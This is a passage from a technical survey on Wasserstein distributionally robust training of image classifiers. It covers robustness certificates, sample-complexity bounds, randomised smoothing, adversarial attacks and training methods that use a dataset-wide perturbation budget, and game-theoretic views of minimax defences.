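The surrogate of a single image is more informative because it bounds the loss on every altered version of that image. By definition, the loss on an altered version z of an image z₀ is at most φ_γ(θ; z₀) + γc(z, z₀). If the surrogate is 0.1 and γ is 0.37, the loss stays below ln 2 for every ℓ2 change smaller than about 1.26, so the predicted label cannot change. Sinha and colleagues mention that such bounds are possible, but the certificates in their experiments are all averages. A bound for one image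 also requires proof that the search found the global maximum for that image.

### From the training images to new ones

Training fits θ to the training images, so the resulting parameters may suit those images and do worse on others. The term sₙ therefore has to allow for every θ that training might have produced. Sinha and colleagues use covering numbers to measure how varied the network's possible loss functions are. A covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate all of them to a given accuracy.

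If the loss changes at a limited rate with the parameters, sₙ shrinks like √(k/n) for k parameters and n training images. For a network with a million parameters trained on MNIST's 60,000 images, √(k/n) is about 4.1, before multiplying by constants that depend on the scale of the loss. By comparison, guessing at random among the ten digits gives a loss of 2.3. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that covering numbers can become prohibitively large for deep networks and the resulting bounds may be too weak for security-critical uses.

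They also prove that the attacker's average transport cost on the training images is close to its average on new images, and that the gap also shrinks like √(k/n).

For a fixed set of test images, the certificate needs no statistical error term. Duality applies to any distribution, including one that gives each test image equal weight, so the worst-case average loss on those images is at most γρ plus their average surrogate loss. This bound also covers an attacker who may perturb each image separately by up to ρ, as measured by the transport cost.

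Test images that played no part in choosing θ or γ can also support a claim about new data. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. To bound the error rate, the tester can cap every surrogate at ln 2, which is enough to count an image as one full error. With 10,000 test images, the bound for new data is then 1.5 percentage points higher than the bound for the test set, at 99% confidence. This method doesn't need covering numbers because the classifier is already fixed, but converting loss to error may still make the bound loose.

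### How much training data is enough

A test set can check a classifier only after training, so it can't guarantee in advance that training on n examples will produce a robust one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn gave the first such guarantee for Wasserstein DRO. They made the ball around the training data large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. When it does, the worst-case loss over the ball is an upper bound on the true loss.

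The radius this requires shrinks far too slowly for images, as the earlier CIFAR-10 calculation showed. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) gives its order as n^(−1/max(2, d)) for n samples with d features. The exponent depends on d because samples fill a high-dimensional space slowly. A grid of points 0.1 apart needs about 100 points to fill a unit square and about 10 billion to fill a ten-dimensional unit cube.

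Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, don't require the ball to contain the true distribution. They keep the radius δ fixed and compare the ball around the training data with a ball of the same size around the true distribution. By duality, the worst-case loss over either ball depends on an average surrogate, and averages over n examples settle down at a rate of 1/√n whatever the dimension. With probability 1 − α, the trained classifier's worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable one by at most

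$$\frac{48\,\mathfrak{C}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48\,\Lambda D^p}{\sqrt n\,\delta^{p-1}}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

Here ℭ measures the variety of possible loss functions through covering numbers, Λ is their Lipschitz constant, D is the largest distance between two data points, M is the highest possible loss and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance.

The rate no longer depends on the dimension, but the constants are large. For p = 2, Λ = D = 1 and δ = 0.1, reducing the middle term to 0.1 takes 23 million examples. With a radius of 0.01, it would take 2.3 billion, which is odd because a weaker attacker should not make learning harder. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) makes a similar objection to an early version of the bound, which became infinite as the radius approached zero. The paper derives an alternative.

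To approximate training at a chosen radius, Lee and Raginsky suggest running WRM over a fine grid of prices from 0 to Λ/δ^(p−1).

Gao instead lets the radius shrink like 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The true distribution may then lie far outside the ball, but the true loss still exceeds the worst-case loss by at most a term of order 1/n. Over a small ball, the worst-case loss is roughly the average loss plus the radius times a measure of how steeply the loss varies with the data. Random error in the average loss also depends on that steepness and shrinks like 1/√n, so a radius of the same order makes the added term large enough to cover the error.

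Gao's result supports using Wasserstein training to do well on ordinary new data. It guarantees little protection against an attacker, because the attacker's budget does not shrink as the defender collects more examples.

Birrell and Shen return to a fixed budget and remove the odd dependence on the radius. Their bounds also cover transport costs outside the Wasserstein family, including the per-input budget and its softer versions. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and there are 60,000 training examples, the probability is at most e⁻¹², or about 6 in a million, that the best worst-case loss on the training data differs from the true one, in a given direction, by more than a complexity term plus 0.01.

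The complexity term is the larger obstacle. It again depends on covering numbers, so it can be very large for a deep network. Allowing for an attacker adds little to it. A per-input budget adds nothing, and a soft version whose cost rises with the square of the distance beyond ε adds about as much as two extra dimensions. In these bounds, most of the difficulty of guaranteeing robust training is already present in ordinary training.

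Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, allow the classifier to be any rule for assigning probabilities to labels, and assume that the attacker's transport cost rises smoothly with distance. Their bound on the extra worst-case loss from learning on a finite sample shrinks only like n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the number of dimensions, for d of three or more. Restricting the classifier therefore makes the faster rates possible. The bound improves if the data have a lower effective dimension than their number of features, as photographs may well do.

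They also prove two central limit theorems for the lowest achievable worst-case loss. In the first, the value computed from a sample of n data points is approximately normally distributed, with a spread of order 1/√n, around its average over such samples. That average may differ from the true value. The second is centred on the true value but requires adding random noise to the data. Both require a related optimisation problem to have a unique solution, which Kim and Kwon prove for two classes under further conditions.

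A hard per-input budget can break results of this kind. In the paper's example, three equally common classes sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker can move each point by an ℓ1 distance of up to 1. All three can reach (0, 0), where no classifier can tell them apart, so the lowest achievable error is 2/3. If the third point starts further left by any amount, however small, it can no longer meet the others, and the lowest achievable error drops to 1/3.

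### Certificates for single images

Other methods certify the label of one image at a time under a per-input budget. Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation does this by computing a set that contains every output the network could produce within the budget. The corner in each ReLU makes this difficult, so if a ReLU's input can lie anywhere from −1 to 3, the relaxation replaces the bent line with the triangle whose vertices are the line's two ends and its corner. At an input of 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75.

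With a triangle for every such ReLU, finding the worst output becomes a linear programme, in which any local optimum is also a global one. If the correct label still scores highest at the worst output, no attack within the budget can change it. If another label scores higher, the image may still be safe, because the triangles include outputs that no real image produces. Sinha and colleagues note that such relaxations may be hard to scale to large networks.

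Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box. Cohen and colleagues developed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the label the network gives most often. If a label has probability Φ(a) under this noise, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability stays at least Φ(a − r/σ) when the image shifts by an ℓ2 distance r. The label keeps a majority while r is below σa. With σ = 0.5 and a label the network gives 90% of the time, a is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

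The tester can only estimate the probability from a finite number of noisy copies, so this certificate holds with high probability, while Wong and Kolter's is certain. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) lists the share of ImageNet photographs that Cohen and colleagues' networks classified correctly with a certificate of at least the given ℓ2 radius:

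| Noise σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. The sudden drops to zero come from the limited number of noisy copies. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that that label's probability is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ.

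These results are early, and the paper that lists them improved on them by wide margins at every radius by combining smoothing with adversarial training. The radii are also small. By comparison, changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 photograph by 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit on ImageNet, gives an ℓ2 change of about 6.1.

### Smoothing against a shifted distribution

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applies smoothing to a perturbation budget shared across the whole dataset. Its certificate is a lower bound on accuracy for every distribution within a Wasserstein ball, so it does not require converting loss to error or limiting the network's curvature.

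If a classifier adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each image's pixels and labels the result once, moving an image by an ℓ2 distance r can lower its chance of a correct label by at most 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1. This bound is concave in r, so for a given average distance, its average over images is largest when the attacker moves every image equally far. With σ = 0.5 and an average distance of 0.1, accuracy falls by at most 8 percentage points, so a classifier with 80% accuracy under noise would keep at least 72% on every distribution in the Wasserstein ball of that radius.

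Estimating that accuracy over a whole distribution takes about as many noisy samples as certifying a single image with ordinary smoothing, because each image needs only one noisy copy.

Kumar and colleagues also replace pixel noise with random changes to colour, hue, or brightness and saturation, and measure distance by the size of these changes. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy was often higher than an undefended network's actual accuracy under the same shift. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was close to the actual accuracy of a network trained with the same kind of noise.

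## Attacks and training methods that use a dataset-wide budget

A certificate gives a lower bound on accuracy under a dataset-wide budget. An upper bound requires an attack that can divide the budget between images. In 2023, Bai and colleagues published what they believe to be the first such attack. They note that even researchers who trained networks against a distributional attacker had until then tested them with per-input attacks. For instance, the main comparison of WRM with other methods used PGD with the same limit for every digit image.

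### How fast the worst-case loss rises

For a small budget, the attacker's best plan has a simple formula. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's pixels. A small change of size t in the best direction raises the loss on that image by about t‖g‖∗, where ‖g‖∗ is the dual norm of the gradient. The attacker chooses a t for each image and wants the average of t‖g‖∗ to be as large as possible, while the average of tᵖ stays within δᵖ. For an order p above 1, the solution is

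$$t=\delta\left(\frac{\|g\|_*}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1}\quad\text{with}\quad \Upsilon=\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}\quad\text{and}\quad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The worst-case average loss V then grows with the radius as

$$V(\delta)=V(0)+\delta\,\Upsilon+o(\delta)$$

where o(δ) is an error that becomes negligible next to δ as δ shrinks.

With p = 2, q is also 2, and the attacker changes each image in proportion to the steepness of its loss. With p = ∞, q is 1, so the exponent is zero and every image gets the same change. Suppose that four images have gradients with dual norms of 1, 1, 3 and 5, and that δ = 0.03:

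| Attacker | Change to each image | Predicted rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input budget (p = ∞) | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.075 |
| Dataset-wide budget (p = 2) | 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.090 |

The squares of the order-2 changes average 0.0009, which is δ², so both attackers use their whole budget. The order-2 attacker does more damage by changing the first two images less and the last one more.

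WRM's attacker also changes each image in proportion to the steepness of its loss when γ is high. With ℓ2 changes and a transport cost of half the squared distance, the two attacks coincide at γ = Υ/δ, which is 100 in this example. For a small radius, a defender can therefore calculate the matching γ instead of searching for it. The formula also requires weaker assumptions about the network than WRM's guarantee does, because it assumes a limit on how fast the loss can change but not on how fast its gradient can.

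### An attack that shares its budget

Bai and colleagues turn the formula into an attack with many small steps:

1. Compute the gradient for every test image, and from these compute Υ.
2. Change each image by a small amount proportional to (‖g‖∗/Υ)^(q−1), in the direction that raises its loss fastest.
3. Measure the total change across the dataset. If it exceeds δ, scale all the changes down by the same factor.
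4. Repeat, with new gradients.

For example, if the changes have a root mean square of 0.04 and δ is 0.03, the third step multiplies every change by 0.75. Strictly, this step should use the Wasserstein distance, which may pair an altered image with a different original. Finding the best pairing takes a lot of computation, so the researchers pair each image with its own altered version.

At p = ∞ with an ℓ∞ limit, a single step of this attack is FGSM and repeated steps are PGD.

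The choice of loss matters far more here than under a per-input budget. Cross-entropy is steepest on images the network already misclassifies. With two labels, its slope with respect to the gap between the two scores is one minus the correct label's probability. The slope is 0.01 for an image whose correct label has a probability of 0.99, and 0.9 for a misclassified image whose correct label has a probability of 0.1. If pixels affect both images' scores equally strongly, the order-2 attacker changes the misclassified image 90 times as much, without causing a new error. An attacker with a per-input budget also changes misclassified images, but this doesn't reduce how much it can change the others.

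To prevent this, Bai and colleagues modify the ratio loss from AutoAttack by setting it to zero for misclassified images. Once an image is misclassified, its gradient becomes zero and the attack stops changing it.

They tested leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and the average accuracies show how much the modification matters:

| Limit on the change | AutoAttack, per-input | Order 2, cross-entropy | Order 2, ratio loss | Order 2, modified ratio loss |
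|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

An order-2 attacker can copy any per-input attack, so if the model's accuracy is higher than under AutoAttack, the search has missed a stronger attack. This happens with both unmodified losses under the ℓ∞ limit. With the modified loss, accuracy is lower than under AutoAttack, by 12 points for ℓ∞ and 14 points for ℓ2.

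The dataset-wide test also separates networks that score almost the same on the standard one. Two WideResNet-70-16 networks by Gowal and colleagues have accuracies of 66.11% and 65.88% under a per-input ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Under the order-2 attack, the first network's accuracy falls to 59.34% and the second's to 50.55%, although the second has the higher clean accuracy. A per-input test counts only the images within ε of the decision boundary, but under a shared budget the measured accuracy also depends on how far the other images are from the boundary.

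### Estimating accuracy without a long attack

The 50-step attacks took between 1 and 12 hours per network. Bai and colleagues also derive quick estimates from the formula for the worst-case loss. Let A be the clean accuracy, A_δ the accuracy under attack, and C and W the average losses on correctly classified and misclassified images. Each image that changes sides should raise the total loss by about W − C, which gives

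$$A_\delta\ \ge\ A-\frac{\delta\,\Upsilon}{W-C}+o(\delta)$$

If C = 0.2, W = 2.2 and the predicted rise in loss is 0.36, accuracy falls by at most 0.36/(2.2 − 0.2) = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. This gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and a one-step attack gives an upper bound. For a batch of 100 images, computing both bounds takes 0.17 to 1.46 seconds, depending on the architecture, while AutoAttack takes 175 to 2,369 seconds.

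Bai and colleagues call these bounds certified, but the lower one is not a certificate in the usual sense, because it ignores an error of unknown size. It also assumes that images misclassified under attack closely resemble those misclassified without one. An efficient attacker pushes images only just across the decision boundary, where their loss may be about 0.7 instead of 2.2. A rise of 0.36 in the loss could then produce many more errors than the estimate allows. The supposed lower bound was higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks at a per-input budget of 8/255. Bai and colleagues recommend the estimates only for small budgets, and even there the gap between the two bounds under order-2 attacks varied greatly between networks.

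### Counting errors instead of loss

The exact worst-case error rate depends only on how far each image is from the decision boundary. In 2020, Ho-Nguyen and Wright showed that finding this rate is a fractional knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable mix of items within a fixed budget, and the mix can include part of an item. Every correctly classified image has the same value to the attacker and uses an amount of the budget equal to its distance from the boundary raised to the power p. The attacker therefore moves the nearest images first and splits the last one, as in the four-image example that introduced the Wasserstein ball.

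For a linear classifier, the distance is known exactly. An image with a positive margin m lies m/‖w‖∗ from the boundary. Putting this into the duality theorem with p = 1 and rescaling the weights turns training against the worst-case error into the problem

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \ \delta\,\|w\|_*+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min\{1,\ \max\{0,\,1-m_i\}\}$$

The loss inside the sum is the ramp loss. It is zero for margins above 1, rises linearly as the margin falls to 0, and stays at 1 for negative margins.

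Moving 1% of an image's weight a long way was almost the best attack under the logistic loss, but because the ramp loss is capped, this attack can never add more than 0.01 to it. Although the ramp loss gives a more accurate objective, it is not convex, so training may stop at a poor solution even for a linear model.

For neural networks, researchers nearly always use cross-entropy instead. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, ask when a low worst-case loss implies a low worst-case error. They prove that a loss is guaranteed to rank classifiers in the same order as robust accuracy only if it equals a positive constant times the error count, plus a term that depends only on the label. Cross-entropy does not have this form, because its value changes with the confidence of a correct prediction.

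Ranking classifiers by worst-case loss can favour one that is almost always wrong under attack over one that no attack can fool. For example, suppose there is a single data point with two possible labels. Classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 everywhere, so no attack can fool it, and its worst-case loss is 0.673. Classifier B gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at one nearby point, where the probability is 0.499. If the budget lets the attacker move 95% of the weight to that point, B has an error rate of 95%, but its worst-case loss is only 0.95 × 0.695 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.660. Training to minimise the worst-case loss would therefore select B. Le and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every order p and every positive radius, and that B's error rate can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

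This construction needs a classifier that fails at one isolated point, and real networks are seldom like that. The paper also compares trained CIFAR-10 networks with a common reference network on real test images. One trained network had higher accuracy than the reference under attack but also higher cross-entropy, at orders 1, 2 and ∞. Robey and colleagues had found a similar mismatch for single images, where the change that most increases the loss may not cause an error. The new result means that solving the attacker's problem exactly would not remove the mismatch between whole classifiers.

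### A stronger attack

Le and colleagues' own attack works on errors from the start. It first estimates the distance from each image to the boundary and then solves the knapsack problem. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, it runs as follows:

1. For each correctly classified image, pick the three wrong labels with the highest scores.
2. For each of these labels, change the image in steps of 2/255 so as to raise that label's score relative to the correct one. Stop when the network makes an error or after 16 steps.
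3. If the network makes an error, halve the interval between the last two images eight times to locate the boundary more closely. Keep the nearest misclassified image from the three searches.
4. Spend the shared budget on the images with the shortest distances, splitting at most one image's weight.

The last step gives the attack much of its advantage. Bai and colleagues' attack can use part of its budget on images that never reach the boundary and push others further past it than necessary. On a ResNet-18 by Sehwag and colleagues, this older attack left an order-2 accuracy of 46.71%. Accuracy fell to 31.42% when the attack kept the older search but also tried larger candidate changes, located the boundary and reallocated the budget, and to 25.19% with the new search.

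The table compares that network with two larger ones, by Wang and colleagues and by Bartoldson and colleagues. All the budgets are 8/255, and the per-input column gives the lowest accuracy that Le and colleagues found with any of their attacks:

| Network | Clean | Per-input | Order 2, older attack | Order 2, new attack | Order 1, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.82% | 58.72% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
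| Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.46% | 52.34% | 34.73% | 21.74% |
| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 46.71% | 25.19% | 12.89% |

The new attack gave the lowest order-2 accuracy on every CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet network in the study, except an undefended network that every attack reduced to zero. It was also faster on average than the older attack. Under a per-input budget it was not the strongest attack, leaving the Bartoldson network with 76.05% accuracy. The true order-2 accuracies may therefore be lower, because better estimates of the distances would let the attacker get more images misclassified within the same budget.

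Given these results, the earlier fall in the RobustBench average from 57.66% to 45.46% probably understates the damage considerably, because the attack that caused it leaves much of a shared budget unused.

### Training for both kinds of budget

In 2023, Bai and colleagues described two simple defences based on the first-order formula, but did not test them. One adds δΥ to the ordinary training loss, and the other trains on images altered by a single step of the shared-budget attack.

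Bui and colleagues had already proposed a common framework for such methods in 2022. An ordinary Wasserstein ball describes only the altered dataset, but TRADES also needs to know which original image each altered one came from. The framework therefore lets the attacker choose a coupling π of original images x and altered images x′ under an average budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x',\,y)\sim\pi}\big[J(\theta;\,x,\,x',\,y)\big]$$

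With p = ∞, the framework reduces to PGD training if J = L(f(x′), y) and to TRADES if J = L(f(x), y) + βL(f(x), f(x′)). Lowering p to 2 gives either method a dataset-wide budget. The framework shows how the methods are related, but it doesn't make the maximum over couplings easier to find.

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, apply this change to TRADES with β = 6. Since users are likely to care about both kinds of attack, they start from networks that already resist per-input attacks and train them for up to 20 more epochs (passes through the data). The attacker uses the modified ratio loss, while the network trains on cross-entropy because the ratio loss is flat on misclassified images and gives no gradient to correct them.

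The shared budget creates a practical problem, because Υ depends on every training image and changes whenever the network does. The researchers estimate it before each update from a random tenth of the training set. A batch whose own value is Υ_B then receives the budget

$$\delta_B=\delta\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon}$$

For example, if the loss on a batch is 1.2 times as steep as usual, the batch's budget rises from 8/255 to 9.6/255. A 20-step attack then divides that budget between the images in the batch. This attack is weaker than one on the whole dataset. In one check on the original TRADES network, accuracy was 64.0% under this attack, 57.6% under the full order-2 attack and 70.6% under the per-input attack.

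Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five networks from RobustBench. The original TRADES network and a 2024 network by Chen and Lee had used no extra data. A 2020 network by Gowal and colleagues had used extra photographs, and networks by Cui and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues had used 20 million synthetic images each. Fine-tuning used only 40,000 of the original CIFAR-10 images. The test accuracies before and after were:

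| Network | Clean | Per-input attack | Order-2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Gowal | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| Cui | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| Wang | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

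Order-2 accuracy rose for all five networks, but accuracy under the per-input attack rose only for the two originally trained without extra data. It fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may have undone some of what those three had learned from a larger one, which would also be consistent with the drop in clean accuracy. The researchers suggest training from scratch with separate terms for the two attackers, but expect this to take much more computation.

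The shared budget may not have caused the gains on the first two networks. Twenty more epochs of ordinary TRADES training might also have helped, and the tests do not include that comparison.

A second weakness of the evaluation is that the order-2 tests used the same kind of attack, with the same loss, as the training. On the Wang network before fine-tuning, order-2 accuracy is 34.73% under the attack of Le and colleagues, compared with 52.14% in the table. Part of the improvement after fine-tuning could therefore be resistance to the kind of attack used in training. The per-input figures come from 20-step PGD, which is also weaker than AutoAttack.

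### Low prices and many peaks

Another group of methods uses a fixed penalty, as WRM does, but sets it low enough to allow large changes. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue that useful penalties are too low for WRM's guarantee to hold, so gradient ascent may stop at a poor local maximum.

One remedy is to replace the single worst image with a random choice among bad ones. Sinkhorn DRO, by Wang, Gao and Xie, adds an entropy term to the transport cost, which penalises the attacker for concentrating an image's weight on a few points. Apart from a constant, the robust surrogate becomes

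$$\tau\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\exp\left(\frac{L(\theta;\,z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

where the average runs over a reference distribution of possible images and τ sets the strength of the entropy term. As τ approaches zero, this approaches the maximum that WRM uses. Suppose there are three equally common candidates, for which the loss minus the penalty is 1, 0.9 and 0. With τ = 0.1, the attacker gives them about 73%, 27% and almost none of the weight. With τ = 0.01, the first gets over 99.9%.

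The smoothed problem has an explicit solution, so training uses samples from a known distribution instead of searching for the highest peak. But sampling is slow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a sampler can get stuck near one peak. Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO is a related method that draws the samples differently.

### An attacker built from a convex function

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues instead look for properties that the best attack must have, one of which is that it wastes no transport. In their two-dimensional example, gradient ascent moves a point at (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and a point at (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances add up to 36.6. If the two points swap destinations, the altered dataset and its average loss stay the same, but the total falls to 28.0. Gradient ascent therefore used 8.6 more units of transport than it needed to reach the same loss.

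An attack is cyclically monotone if no group of points could exchange their perturbed versions and reduce the total transport. The researchers prove that the best attack always has this property, and that any attack falls short of the best penalised loss by at least γ times the average transport that such exchanges could remove.

Their simpler method, multi-start particle ascent, runs gradient ascent on every image in a batch. It then replaces an image's altered version with another image's if that gives the first image a higher loss minus penalty, and repeats both steps. If the images are sampled from a distribution that covers the whole space, the probability of getting arbitrarily close to the best attack approaches 1 as the batch grows, whatever the penalty weight. The guarantee is of little use for photographs, which have thousands of dimensions and would need enormous batches.

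The other method makes waste impossible. By a classical theorem, a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it follows the slope of a convex function, one that curves upwards or stays straight. In one dimension, the slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so a map that sends each point to the slope there keeps the points in order.

The method therefore trains a second neural network, ψ, that is convex in its input, and uses its gradient as the attack:

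$$T(x)=\nabla\psi(x)$$

To keep ψ convex, every weight from one layer to the next is positive, and each layer applies a function that is convex and never decreases. Weights directly from the input can have either sign. At the start, ψ is close to half the squared length of x, so its gradient is close to x and the attack changes almost nothing. Training then alternates between several steps that adjust ψ to raise the loss minus the penalty and one step that adjusts the classifier to lower the loss on the images T(x).

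The researchers compared these methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a per-input ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Wasted transport | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 0.20% | – | – |
| Per-input adversarial training | 90.05% | 50.26% | 0.0008 | 659 s |
| Gradient ascent at a fixed price | 90.08% | 48.86% | 0.0008 | 1,320 s |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00% | 49.61% | 0.0014 | 6,241 s |
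| Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO | 91.03% | 50.37% | 0.0056 | 6,396 s |
| Unrestricted attack network | 89.46% | 44.27% | 0.0033 | 11,051 s |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 0.0005 | 3,612 s |
| Convex attack network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 0.0000001 | 4,037 s |

The convex network has the highest robust accuracy, 7.5 points above ordinary adversarial training, but takes about six times as long. The entropy-based methods gain little over gradient ascent and take almost five times as long, although a rival group ran these experiments. The convex network's accuracy was only 0.4 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, so simple gradient masking is unlikely to explain its advantage.

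Wasted transport is a less convincing explanation for the advantage. Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO has the most wasted transport but the third-highest robust accuracy. The wasted amounts are also tiny compared with the squared size of a typical attack, which is 0.25 for a change of 0.5. If no image moves by more than 0.5 and all the originals are more than 1 apart, every altered image is closest to its own original, so swapping which originals they are paired with cannot reduce transport. Two CIFAR-10 images whose colour values differ by 0.1 on average are at least 5.5 apart. Swaps that reduce transport should therefore be rare at this scale, and the advantage may come from something else, such as using one attack network for all the images.

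In tests by Bai and colleagues, state-of-the-art networks from RobustBench scored an average of 75.78% under the same attack and budget, 18 points above the convex method. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say that they did not aim for a leading result and that their methods could be combined with stronger training recipes, but it is unknown whether the gain would remain.

They also tested the networks on unattacked data. Volpi and colleagues had already used Wasserstein DRO in 2018 to improve performance on kinds of data absent from training. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs in the same classes, the convex method scored 82.56%, the highest of the robust methods but below ordinary training's 87.12%. On images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, it averaged 82.77% and multi-start particle ascent averaged 83.23%, compared with 81.92% for ordinary training.

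None of the CIFAR-10 attacks in this comparison used a dataset-wide budget, so although the training objective came from Wasserstein DRO, the comparison shows a gain only under the standard per-input test. The fine-tuned networks, by contrast, improved consistently only under the order-2 test. Running the attack of Le and colleagues on both groups of networks would show whether either kind of training protects against an attacker who divides a budget across the dataset.

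### Who could have a dataset-wide budget

Some attackers do face a limit on the average change across images. Someone who uploads thousands of altered images past moderators who inspect a random sample might care about the total visible change, and would accept a few obvious alterations in exchange for many successes. The attacker wouldn't need to see all the images in advance. By the duality theorem, they can fix a penalty γ and attack an image whenever its distance to the boundary, raised to the power p, is below 1/γ. They could choose a suitable γ using earlier images from the same source.

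A per-input budget describes an attack better than a dataset-wide budget when the attacker wants one particular face or road sign misread. The attacker then cares only about the change to that image and has no other images to change less in exchange. A per-input budget is also the better description when every image must pass inspection separately.

An average limit also permits changes that a per-input limit would rule out. Le and colleagues' search reaches changes of 32/255, four times the usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid labels even within 8/255, so some of the errors behind the low order-2 accuracies may occur on images that people would also label differently. A threat model could exclude large changes by making the transport cost infinite beyond a fixed distance. The attacker could still divide the budget among inputs, but each change would be capped.

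## Minimax defences as games between classifier and attacker

In minimax training, the defender commits to a classifier and the attacker sees it before replying. The lowest worst-case error the defender can reach under these rules is the minimax value. If the attacker had to commit first and the defender could then pick a classifier for the altered data, the outcome would be the maximin value. With R(θ, a) for the error of classifier θ under attack plan a,

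$$\max_{a\in A}\ \min_{\theta}\ R(\theta,a)\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\ \max_{a\in A}\ R(\theta,a)$$

The inequality always holds, because the player who moves second can adapt to the other's choice. A gap between the two sides means that a player gains by keeping its choice secret. The left side corresponds to the weaker attacker, who can't see the classifier and hopes that one attack will transfer to it.

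### Two classifiers and two attacks

Suppose that the defender has two classifiers, the attacker has two attacks, and the error rates are as follows:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 60% | 20% |
| Classifier 2 | 10% | 50% |

The defender's best fixed choice is classifier 2, which has a worst-case error of 50%. An attacker who commits first does best with attack B, and the defender then chooses classifier 1, which has an error of 20%.

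In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium is pure if both players make fixed choices, and this game has no pure equilibrium. Attack A beats classifier 1, so the defender switches to classifier 2. The attacker then switches to attack B, and the defender goes back to classifier 1.

If the defender tosses a fair coin for each image after the attacker has submitted it, either attack causes an average error of 35%, even if the attacker knows the odds. The attacker can also guarantee 35% by using attack A three times in eight. These two random strategies form a mixed equilibrium, and the order of play no longer matters.

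### When a fixed classifier is enough

Choosing between classifiers at random can help the defender partly because it has so few of them. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) motivates randomisation with points on a line. Half the data has the label −1 and lies at 0, and the other half has the label +1 and is split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, the other only to the right of 1/2, and the attacker can make either of them wrong on every point. Choosing between the two with a fair coin lowers the error to 75%. But a classifier that always answers −1 has an error of 50% under any attack. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move all the points to 0.

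*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proves that a pure equilibrium exists for two classes if the attacker has a per-input budget of ε and the defender may use any decision region. The result holds in Euclidean space and in other spaces with a suitable midpoint property. The game's value is the lowest error any classifier can reach (the Bayes error) on a pair of altered class distributions, each within an ∞-Wasserstein distance of ε from the original.

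Their minimax theorem assumed that each class has a probability density, which a finite set of images does not have. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) removed this assumption.

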